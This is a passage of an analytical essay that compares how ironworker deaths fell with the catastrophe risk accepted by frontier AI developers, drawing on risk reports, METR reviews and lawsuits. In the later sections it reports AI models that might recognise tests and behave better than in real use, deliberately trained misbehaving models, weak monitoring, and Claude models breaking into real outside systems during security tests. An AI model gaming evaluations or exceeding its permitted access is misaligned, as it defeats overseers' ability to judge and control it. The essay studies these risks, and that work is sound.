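The average federal fine for a serious violation was $4,678. When a worker died, the median federal penalty was $16,550, which is also the most OSHA can charge for a single serious violation. Wilful or repeated violations can cost ten times as much. OSHA did not raise its penalties for inflation in 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Hawaii OSHA Keeps Penalty Levels Unchanged for 2026* (2026). Prosecutors have brought only 144 criminal cases over workers' deaths under the Occupational Safety and Health Act since 1970.

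In the earlier insurance example of two imaginary steel erectors, the median fine would add only 7 per cent to what a death costs the large firm in premiums, but two-thirds to what it costs the small firm. Fines may therefore matter more for small contractors, because insurance gives them less reason to prevent deaths.

The shortage of inspectors also limits what inspections can achieve. If each visit reduced a workplace's injuries by 9.4 per cent for five years, and inspectors visited each workplace once every 191 years, inspections would reduce injuries across all workplaces by only about a quarter of one per cent.

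That calculation is too pessimistic for building sites, because OSHA inspects construction far more often than most industries, and Congress restricts its inspections of small employers in low-risk ones. Contractors may also follow a rule without being inspected, because they fear an inspection or because the general contractor insists. Between 1992 and 2024 the ironworkers' death rate fell by about three-quarters even though the number of workers per inspector rose, so a growing inspectorate can't explain the improvement, though more inspectors might have saved more lives.

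Enforcement has declined since then. OSHA carried out 20 per cent fewer inspections over six months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Workplace Inspections by OSHA Dropped Over a Six-Month Period of 2025* (2026). The AFL-CIO says the Trump administration has also told inspectors to focus on helping employers comply, and has expanded reductions in fines.

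Advice could prevent accidents if small contractors don't understand the rules, but ignorance seems unlikely to be the main reason contractors break the fall protection standard. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA's Top 10* (2026) reports that it was OSHA's most frequently cited standard in 2026, for the 16th year in a row. The ranking also depends on where inspectors look.

Gaps in OSHA's records will make it hard to judge the effect of these changes. In November 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general again flagged missing injury reports, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). An earlier audit found that, on average, 59 per cent of establishments failed to file their required reports between 2016 and 2020. OSHA couldn't tell whether a given establishment had to file one. The federal census of deaths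 is much more reliable, but its 2024 figures predate the drop in inspections.

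## Would deaths have fallen anyway as people grew richer?

Rising income is the strongest alternative to the explanations so far. Income per head in the United States rose about sevenfold between 1900 and 2000, after inflation, and people with more money usually spend some of it on staying alive. If ironworkers would no longer risk their lives for the old wage, builders had to pay them more or make the work safer, so deaths could have fallen without any new law, union or insurer. Income probably explains a good part of the fall, but it doesn't explain why ironwork became safer so quickly in the 1990s, or why American work was so much deadlier than British work even though American wages were higher.

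### The price of a small risk

*The Value of Saving a Life* (Thaler and Rosen, 1976) describes a labour market in which workers in effect buy safety from their employer by accepting lower pay for a safer job. The employer compares the cost of each precaution with the wages it would save. Some jobs stay dangerous because making them safe costs too much. Changing light bulbs on top of the World Trade Center, for example, would always be riskier than changing them in its offices.

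The value of a statistical life is the money people give up for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. For a job, it is

V = extra pay per year ÷ extra chance of death per year

A blog post, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), quotes a simple example to attack it. Each year, lumberjacks get an extra $1,000 for work that kills one in 1,000 of them. Together, 1,000 lumberjacks get $1 million for one expected death, so V is $1 million.

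The same calculation gives the premium an ironworker should have earned for the risk. *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2003) estimates that V was about $300,000 in 1900 and $600,000 in 1920, in 1990 dollars. At the midpoint of $450,000, a one per cent yearly risk of death should have added $4,500 to a man's annual pay, or about $340 in 1912 dollars. That is about a quarter of the $1,350 he would have earned in fifty full weeks at $27 a week.

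If wages worked this way, a contractor who halved the risk to his fifty ironworkers could have paid each man $170 less a year, saving $8,500 a year in total. Under an early compensation law such as New Jersey's, the same improvement would have saved whoever paid the claims about $680 a year. So wages could have given builders a much stronger reason to prevent deaths than compensation did, but only if pay depended on how dangerous each site was.

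### Estimates for 1940 to 1980

Costa and Kahn used five censuses to compare the hourly pay of full-time men aged 18 to 45 in safer and more dangerous industries. They matched each man's industry to federal figures for its death rate, then estimated

wage = a + b × (deaths per million hours) + effects of age, schooling, race and other characteristics

Workers earn b dollars more per hour in an industry with one more death per million hours. A million hours of work there cost b million dollars more and involve one more death, so V is b million dollars. Among men aged 18 to 30 with some high school education, b was 0.996 in 1940 and 5.347 in 1980. A second version of the calculation, based on percentage differences in pay, gave slightly lower values. The table compares both versions with the extra risk that Costa and Kahn found in construction, converted here to deaths per 100,000 full-time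 workers.

| Year | Value of a statistical life, 1990 dollars | Extra yearly deaths per 100,000 in construction, compared with shops and other trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $1.0 million | 107 |
| 1950 | $1.3-1.8 million | 49 |
| 1960 | $1.7-2.1 million | 30 |
| 1970 | $2.9-3.7 million | 27 |
| 1980 | $4.3-5.3 million | 29 |

The premium for each unit of risk rose while work was getting safer. This suggests that workers wanted more safety, because if safety had only become cheaper to provide, the premium should have stayed the same or fallen. V also rose faster than income, going up by 1.5 to 1.7 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in national income per head.

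The estimate of how fast V rose with income uses data from only five years, and the figure for 1960 could be due to chance. Federal surveys included too many large firms, which probably made work look safer than it was and V look higher. When Costa and Kahn allowed for non-fatal injuries, one of their 1980 estimates fell by about a quarter. But the men who mind danger least tend to take the most dangerous jobs, so the premium understates what other men would have wanted. Costa and Kahn think V grew at least as fast as they estimate.

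Their figures for construction fit the income explanation well until 1960 but poorly afterwards. The extra risk fell by 72 per cent between 1940 and 1960, while V roughly doubled. Over the next twenty years V rose two and a half times, but the extra risk hardly changed. Better reporting may have hidden some improvement, since from 1972 firms could be fined for failing to report. But if income were the main cause, the risk should have kept falling.

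Besides income, Costa and Kahn list better equipment, unions, regulation, higher compensation payments and the decline of piece rates among the probable causes. They find that at least four-fifths of the fall in the average death rate came from industries becoming safer, rather than from workers moving into safer ones. Construction alone accounted for 35 to 44 per cent of it.

### Did dangerous work pay more?

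Linder denies that employers paid workers extra for the danger they faced. The idea that they did goes back to Adam Smith, who assumed that a man was perfectly free to choose and change his trade. American judges adopted it in the 1840s, when they ruled that a worker's wage already covered the ordinary risks of his job. But John Stuart Mill wrote that when there were too many workers, the worst jobs were almost always the worst paid, because the people who did them had no choice. In 1888 a British court ruled for an injured carpenter on similar grounds, saying that "his poverty, not his will" had accepted the danger.

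Linder's most useful evidence compares construction labourers with other labourers. In the 1980s, 39.5 per 100,000 construction labourers died at work each year, against about 17 per 100,000 other labourers. In 1970, union labourers in construction earned 13 per cent more than those in other industries, but non-union ones earned 1 per cent less. Linder concludes that the non-union men were paid nothing for the extra danger and the union men only a modest amount.

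Linder's figures are weaker evidence than they look. If a life is valued at $5 million, a difference of 22.5 deaths per 100,000 should add about $1,100 to a year's pay, or between 5 and 6 per cent for a labourer on $20,000. A premium of 13 per cent is therefore more than the theory predicts. By 1980 the non-union premium was 16 per cent, more than double the 7 per cent that union men received. Builders might have paid extra for other reasons, such as bad weather or long spells without work, but the 1980 figures still don't support Linder's claim that non-union labourers got no extra pay for the risk.

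The wider literature is just as divided. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reviewed more than 60 studies of pay and deadly work from ten countries, most of which try to measure a pay premium for risk. But Costa and Kahn's list of earlier American estimates for the 1970s and 1980s runs from $200,000 to nearly $26 million a life, so the estimates depend heavily on the data and assumptions. Linder cites several studies in which non-union workers in deadly jobs earned less than similar workers in safe ones.

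In a paper described in *Risk without reward* (2023), Peter Dorman and Les Boden entirely reject the theory that workers earn more for doing dangerous jobs. They argue that its supporters use it to claim that workers need little safety regulation. In the version published by the Economic Policy Institute, they point to nursing assistants, who get hurt at more than twice the average rate but earn barely enough to keep a family of four out of poverty. This is a good argument against the view that the labour market treats such workers fairly, but a poor test of whether danger raises pay, because it doesn't compare them with equally skilled people in safer jobs. Poorer workers may accept danger for a small premium because they need the money more.

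Ironworkers earned $27 for a full week when the national average was about $15. The gap was big enough to include a premium of $340 a year, but skill, union bargaining and idle winters could also explain the gap. If builders' wages had included an allowance for uninsured accidents, they should have fallen when workers' compensation arrived, as wages did in coal and lumber. They didn't fall in the unionised building trades, and Fishback and Kantor think unions prevented the cut. In one version of their coal estimates, non-union wages fell by $2.68 for each extra dollar of expected benefits, while union wages fell by only 44 cents.

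Even a generous wage premium might not have made any particular building safer. An ironworkers' local negotiated one wage for the whole city. As with a flat insurance premium, a contractor who planked his floors paid the same rate as one who didn't, so he would not have saved the $8,500. Planking might still have helped him hire good men or keep them.

### Immigration, turnover and booms

Workers can demand safety or higher pay only if employers can't easily replace them. Before the First World War, about a million immigrants a year came to the United States from Europe. Linder gives an extreme example from the 1830s, when 600 Irish immigrants a year died digging a canal near New Orleans. Slave owners wouldn't risk a slave worth $900 on such work, but a contractor lost no such investment when a hired man died. Congress sharply restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924, which should have given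 employers more reason to look after the men they had.

This effect is hard to find in building. There is no reliable death rate for ironworkers in the 1920s, and by the early 1930s mass unemployment had given contractors plenty of replacements again. Yet the Golden Gate Bridge's builders then worked for more than three and a half years without a death. Costa and Kahn found no sign that, from 1940 onwards, foreign-born men worked in deadlier industries than similar men born in America. Non-white men did work in deadlier industries, with about 8 more deaths per 100,000 in 1940, but that gap had closed by 1980.

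Lower turnover probably helped more. In a survey that Linder cites, workers who had been in a job for one to three months had three times as many injuries as those who had been there for one to three years. Fewer than 30 per cent of beginners told management about severe hazards, compared with 70 per cent of people with five to ten years in the job. If new men have three times the risk of experienced men, cutting their share of a crew from 40 to 20 per cent lowers the crew's average risk by 22 per cent. Aldrich gives lower turnover some of the credit for safer factories between the wars. Building firms had less to gain, because they hired men for one project at a time.

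Aldrich also found that safety got worse in booms, when firms worked their plants to the limit and took on more beginners. This fits poorly with the income explanation, because workers earn more and can change jobs most easily in a boom. The National Safety Council's estimates of construction deaths rose from 1,800 in 1932 to 3,300 in 1941, though much of that increase must have come from having more people at work. *Occupational Fatality Risks in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Mendeloff and Staetsky, 2014) found almost no link between unemployment and the American death rate from 1993 to 2006. It also cites a study of California in the 1960s and 1970s that found no effect of booms on construction deaths. Booms seem to affect injuries more than they affect each worker's chance of being killed, and a boom can't explain a decline that lasted a century.

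### Britain and the United States

Comparing countries better separates the effect of income from that of laws and customs. Linder reports about 16,000 recorded construction deaths in the United Kingdom from 1896 to 1991, or about 167 a year. The Council's estimates for the United States total 147,400 from 1932 to 1992, or about 2,400 a year. The United States had roughly three and a half times as many people as the United Kingdom between 1932 and 1992. If construction employed a similar share of each country's workforce, the American death rate was about four times the British one.

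The real gap between the American and British rates was probably smaller. The Council may have counted far too many deaths, and the British system did not cover all building work. If the Council counted twice the true number of deaths and British officials missed a third of British ones, the American rate was only about 40 per cent higher. But the British total includes the years before 1932, when building was probably more dangerous. Leaving those years out could widen the gap.

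Comparisons over shorter periods are more reliable, and they give a surprisingly steady ratio.

| Work | US deaths per 100,000 workers | British deaths per 100,000 workers | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mining, 1900-04 (soft coal in the US) | 353 | 128 | 2.8 | Aldrich |
| Railways, 1901 | 250 | 89 | 2.8 | Aldrich |
| Construction, about 2006 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | Mendeloff and Staetsky |

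American workers in 1900 earned more than British workers but had more dangerous jobs. Aldrich thinks the high wages were partly to blame, because they encouraged firms to save labour by using productive but dangerous methods. American mines, for example, used more blasting than British ones. Between the early 1890s and the early 1900s, the death rate in American soft-coal mines rose by 40 per cent, while the British rate fell by a fifth.

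For the modern figures, Mendeloff and Staetsky removed road crashes and violent deaths from the American count, because Britain leaves out road crashes and has very few violent deaths at work. Both countries' figures include the self-employed, and differences in working hours were too small to matter much. Although British employers report only about half of the non-fatal injuries they should, the safety regulator believes it hears about almost every death. Nobody has checked this thoroughly, but British officials would have to miss most deaths for the true British death rate to match the American one.

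The American construction death rate was only about 50 per cent above the British rate in the early 1990s, but about four times as high by 2010. Americans remained richer throughout, so income can't explain why the gap widened. In the mid-1990s Britain gave building owners and designers legal duties to plan for safety, which may have helped, though British builders may also do less of the most dangerous work. Across the European Union, Mendeloff and Staetsky found lower death rates in countries where senior managers paid attention to safety and firms prepared their own risk assessments. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the difference comes from how firms manage the work rather than what they pay.

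### Sweden, southern Europe and Qatar

Sweden had one of the best records among rich countries. In 2005 its construction death rate was 4.4 per 100,000, compared with 11.1 in the United States and 14.0 in Italy and Spain, according to eLCOSH's *Construction Death and Injury Rates in Selected Industrial Countries* (2007). Lower incomes could explain the higher rates in Italy and Spain, but the United States was not poorer than Sweden.

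But Europe as a whole was not much safer than America. Safety+Health's *Study compares worker deaths in U.S., EU* reports 2.8 deaths per 100,000 workers in the European Union's main industries in 2010, against 3.1 in the United States. Construction made up 26.5 per cent of the European deaths and 20.9 per cent of the American ones, so construction deaths per 100,000 workers across all these industries were slightly higher in Europe. The EU includes many countries poorer than Britain and Sweden, which may be part of the reason.

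Qatar, which hosted the 2022 football World Cup, is one of the richest countries in the world, but poor migrants did most of its building. The Guardian reported in 2021 that more than 6,500 migrants from five South Asian countries had died in Qatar since it won the right to host. That figure covers every cause of death and every kind of job. The organisers counted only three work-related deaths on their stadium projects, but that count left out most of the roads, hotels and other building. The head of the organising committee later put the number of deaths at 400 to 500, and the committee said he had meant all work deaths in the country between 2014 and 2020. Doctors also attributed many young men's deaths to natural causes without a post-mortem, so nobody can work out a reliable death rate.

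For most of that time, a migrant in Qatar needed his employer's permission to change jobs, so the country's growing wealth gave him no way to bargain for a safer site. The income explanation works only if people in danger can refuse the work or demand more pay for it. Most people whom a frontier AI system might harm don't work for its developer, so they can do neither.

### How much of the fall income could explain

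Costa and Kahn's estimates imply that V rose between 20-fold and 28-fold over the twentieth century. Suppose each halving of the death rate costs a builder the same amount. The builder keeps adding precautions until saving one more life would cost more than V, so doubling V halves the death rate. If precautions cost no more in 2000 than in 1900, rising incomes alone could explain a fall of at least 20-fold, which is most of the 26-fold fall among ironworkers.

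But precautions did get more expensive, because they take labor (laying planks, hanging nets, training apprentices) and wages rose roughly in line with income. If the cost of precautions also rose sevenfold, V rose only three- or fourfold relative to that cost, and deaths would be predicted to fall only by the same factor. The predicted fall would be smaller still if each halving of deaths cost more than the one before.

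The answer also depends heavily on how fast V rises with income. Viscusi and Aldy estimate that V rises only 0.5 to 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. On that estimate, V would have roughly tripled over the century while wages rose sevenfold, so precautions that depended on labour would have become harder to justify.

Rising income is least convincing as an explanation for the fall in deaths in the 1990s. Income per head grew by about 2 per cent a year, which would have raised V by 3 to 3.4 per cent a year on Costa and Kahn's estimates. The ironworkers' death rate fell about twice as fast, while the rate for construction as a whole hardly changed in the same economy.

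It seems reasonable to guess that rising incomes alone cut death rates three- or fourfold, though the true figure could be well outside that range. Other causes would then account for a further six- to ninefold fall. Some of that further fall also depended on wealth, because richer owners could afford nets and richer voters could afford inspectors. But in 2006 the United States was richer than Britain and its construction death rate was nearly three times as high, so wealth did not guarantee that builders or governments would spend it on safety.

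## How much risk does frontier AI development accept, and how does it differ from building?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on catastrophic risk, but none of the policies sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Some company leaders and many researchers have put the chance at 5 per cent or more. These figures are guesses, but they are far above the risk that regulators allow in other dangerous industries. It is also much harder to learn from experience about the harms these leaders and researchers fear than about deaths on building sites.

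### Thresholds without probabilities

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies rely on capability thresholds, which are abilities that could cause severe harm unless the developer adds new precautions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. But OpenAI gives no figure for how far the safeguards must reduce the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post, argues that without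 a stated level of assurance the framework isn't much of a commitment.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model called Astra. By December, the public could use a version of Astra. Even Critical, the highest threshold, therefore requires more precautions rather than a ban.

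Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels to catch risks sooner. Google DeepMind (2025) describes making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". According to ConductAtlas, which follows changes in company policies, an internal body must approve a written safety case before any broad release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

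Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers sabotage by AI models, AI that automates research, and two kinds of weapons risk. It includes some numbers. For example, the research threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. But the safety standard is a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, and the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the company's assessment is good enough.

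GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do. It now publishes regular risk reports explaining whether the benefits of its work justify the danger. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Builders also weighed deaths against the value of the building, though seldom in writing.

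### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic grades its risks in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the chance that a model's own actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was much the same in February but had risen to "low" by August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critical commentary, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's individual claims still implied a very low risk, but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

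The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is mainly concerned with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developer would find unacceptable. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic thinks severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if it has. If "very unlikely" means 1 to 5 per cent, and the safeguards would fail to prevent 20 to 50 per cent of the harm, the product of the two is between 0.2 and 2.5 per cent. Two readers who accept both statements could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of about twelve. The two factors also depend on each other. Mowshowitz objects that if such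 misalignment had escaped detection, the safeguards would probably have missed it too.

In October 2026, METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

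Reassurance based on the limits of current models won't last, because developers are working hard to make models more capable. Similarly, a building site that is safe because its frame is only two storeys high may become more dangerous as the frame rises.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing. METR had much more access for a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic this time redacted most of the evidence METR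 had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

METR can publish its disagreements, but it can't stop a release because it lacks the kind of final say proposed for an outside engineer on the Quebec Bridge.

### Probabilities given in public

Company leaders have been more willing to give numbers in interviews. In October 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. In September 2025, when asked for his probability of doom, he gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who founded the developer xAI, said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 per cent. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, declined to give a number in July 2025 because it would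 suggest a precision that doesn't exist, though he thought the risk was probably not negligible.

Amodei's 25 per cent covers every developer and every future model, while Anthropic's rating of "low" covers the models the company had in July 2026, so the two are compatible. A series of risk reports could therefore each find a low risk while the company's own leader expected a large one overall.

In the biggest survey of AI researchers, in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave other groups different versions of the question. The median answer was 5 per cent, both for that version and for one that specified the next 100 years.

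A 5 per cent risk spread evenly over a century is about 51 per 100,000 a year, somewhat more than the death rate among American ironworkers in 2024. So if the typical researcher is right, and the outcome would kill everyone, AI is about as dangerous to an ordinary person as modern ironwork is to an ironworker. Disempowerment might not kill people, though, in which case the comparison overstates the risk of death.

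### Limits borrowed from other industries

Some other industries have numerical limits. In aviation, the probability of a failure that would destroy an airliner should be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. Britain's safety regulator, in guidance first written for nuclear power, set the highest risk it would normally tolerate at one death a year per 1,000 workers and one per 10,000 members of the public. The ironworkers' death rate in 1911-12 was ten times the limit for workers, but the American ironworkers' rate in 2024, about one in 2,600, is within it. The survey's 5 per cent over a century would be five times the limit for the public.

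The physicist Max Tegmark proposed in 2025 that AI developers calculate the probability of losing control of a very advanced system before building it. He compared this to the calculation physicists made before the first atomic bomb test, to check that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made a more cautious proposal, that companies choose an acceptable level of risk and use it to help set capability thresholds, but base most decisions on capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk.

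A risk limit borrowed from another industry would have to reflect the size of the harm. A one in 10,000 chance per year may be reasonable for reactor damage, which usually kills nobody. The same limit for human extinction would allow about 800,000 expected deaths a year, about 160 times the number of people who died at work in the United States in 2024.

Sceptics think any such number would lack a basis. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that a forecaster can draw on past frequencies, a tested theory, or personal judgement. Nothing like an AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no frequencies, and nobody has a theory that predicts one. That leaves judgement, but nobody can check how well a forecaster judges events that have never occurred.

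The estimates support this criticism. In Grace's survey, another group estimated how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. Their median was 10 per cent, double the figure for AI causing it in any way, although the narrower event can't be more likely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Forecasters with strong records on shorter-term questions put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

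An airliner's designers can calculate a tiny probability of failure because they have tested most of the parts many times. They can't do this for software, so aviation regulators don't ask for a failure probability and instead require a stricter development process when a fault would be more dangerous. The developers' "strong arguments" are closer to this approach, and it may be the best available for now. But the sceptics' objection to an estimate of 10 per cent applies to one in a million too, so it doesn't show that the risk is small. A developer who goes ahead is still accepting whatever the risk is.

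### What ten safe years would show

Builders could in principle find out quite quickly whether a precaution worked, because enough workers died each year to measure its effect. If a trade loses 100 men a year on average, it will have 75 or fewer deaths by chance in less than one year in a hundred, so the effect of a measure that cut deaths by a quarter should show up within a year or two. In practice, American officials took most of the century to count the deaths properly.

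A catastrophe that has never happened gives much less to learn from. If its probability is p each year, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. A safe run of n years rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that remains possible is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without a catastrophe | Annual probabilities ruled out |
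|---|---|
| 1 | above 95% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 30 | above 9.5% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 300 | above 1% |

After ten safe years, an annual risk of 20 per cent would still be consistent with the record. It would take about 300 safe years to rule out an annual risk of one per cent, the rate for ironworkers.

The safe years are some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 1 or 10 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50 to 72 per cent. But if they think 0.1 and 1 per cent are equally likely, the same ten years should raise it only to 52 per cent.

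Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the risk stays the same. Developers replace their best models every few months, and a decade of experience with weaker models is little evidence about how a much stronger one will behave. The Quebec Bridge's engineers had the same problem, because its span was longer than any before it. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in March, relied partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence against failures that appear within weeks, but very weak evidence against rare ones.

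Developers can try to learn from tests instead, as engineers do with steel. Anthropic has deliberately trained models to misbehave, partly to see how noticeable the result would be. A steel column carries the same load whether or not anybody is testing it, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report.

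### Who would be harmed

Even the worst building accidents could kill only people on or near the site. After the Quebec Bridge collapsed, other bridges stayed in use, and engineers could find the part that failed and strengthen the next design. An engineered disease or a loss of control over advanced AI might have no such limit, and in the worst cases nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

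Ironworkers bore most of the danger of their work themselves and had some chance to bargain over it, while the public has no such chance with AI developers. People may benefit from AI, perhaps enormously, and Anthropic counts those benefits in AI's favour. But a developer that decides the benefits justify the risk is deciding mostly for people who had no part in the decision.

### Harms that can be counted

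AI also causes more ordinary kinds of harm, such as by helping with fraud, giving bad advice or breaking into computers. The OECD runs a monitor that separates incidents, where AI has caused harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could. The OECD classed Anthropic's August warnings as a hazard in *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026).

AI incidents resemble building accidents in that they happen often enough to count, each does limited damage, and investigators can usually find a cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four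 tests. Checking the connection before each test is a simple remedy, much like planking the floor below ironworkers.

The rate of these incidents, like the death rate among ironworkers, depends on what counts as exposure. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three of the four break-ins, or one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million records of many kinds and found only the same four serious cases, or one in 120 million. The first rate is a better guide to what happens when a model in a security test can get online, because the second mostly reflects how much other work the models did.

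Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed the break-ins only when it searched old records after trouble at OpenAI. The first search missed one. A trade can't learn from accidents that nobody notices, so the building record suggests that developers should start by finding and reporting such cases. It is less clear that fewer small incidents would mean a smaller chance of catastrophe, just as fewer back injuries on a building site need not mean fewer fatal falls.

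### Racing and bidding

A careful contractor risked losing work to a cheaper and more careless rival, and AI developers describe a similar problem. Anthropic gives it as the reason for dropping its promise to pause, writing that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". OpenAI has also made its limits depend on what its rivals do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another company had already released a similar one.

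Anthropic still makes some firm commitments. If it clearly leads its rivals with a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If every rival with such a model can already make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their overall level of safety. Neither commitment applies when several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it might pause in that case too, but that is when a pause would most hurt its competitive position.

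The trap may be worse in AI than in building, because one developer's care protects the public less. A contractor who planked his floors gave his own men the full benefit, whatever happened on other sites. Suppose five AI developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a global catastrophe. The combined risk is 4.9 per cent a year. If one of them cuts its own risk by nine-tenths, the combined risk falls only to 4.0 per cent. Each developer can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little, even though the public faces the combined risk from all five.

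Developers have another argument for staying in the race that contractors rarely needed. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises the standard for everyone by showing that safer methods are practical. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, which included computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. In October 2026 Amodei defended his strategy against these criticisms by pointing to costly decisions such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and a delay in releasing a model called Mythos.

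Both lists seem accurate, and they show a company that will give up some revenue for safety but very little of its position in the race. Amodei has also called for the industry to slow down. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

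## Could lawsuits and insurance lower the risk AI developers accept?

A developer that won't slow down because it fears falling behind its rivals might still take more care if accidents cost it enough. Lawsuits already make some ordinary AI harms expensive for developers, and insurance could give them another financial reason to be careful. Both are much weaker deterrents to a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for the damage and insurers have no past claims to use in setting premiums.

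Workers' compensation put the most pressure on large building firms, but the conditions that made it work there hold only partly for AI.

| | Large builders under workers' compensation | Common AI harms | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harm reliably bring a payment? | usually | no, the victim has to win or settle a suit | no, the developer would run out of money |
| Are there enough claims to learn from? | yes | perhaps soon | no |
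| Does the premium follow the firm's record? | yes | rarely so far | there is no record to follow |

### Suits over harms that have happened

Someone who blames an AI system for an injury is in much the same position as the connector's widow in 1905, who had to sue and prove the contractor at fault. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 case in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that OpenAI's chatbot drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. The litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits that month over a 15-year-old's death and damage to users' mental health. Another mother is suing over her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. OpenAI can argue that users made their own decisions, which resembles the old defence of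 contributory negligence.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 complaints against the company over two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. These eight mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Iowa also objects to how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims.

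The October suits are too new to have produced verdicts. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle suits by several families, without publishing the terms. A private settlement pays the family but doesn't show other families or developers what a court would decide. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

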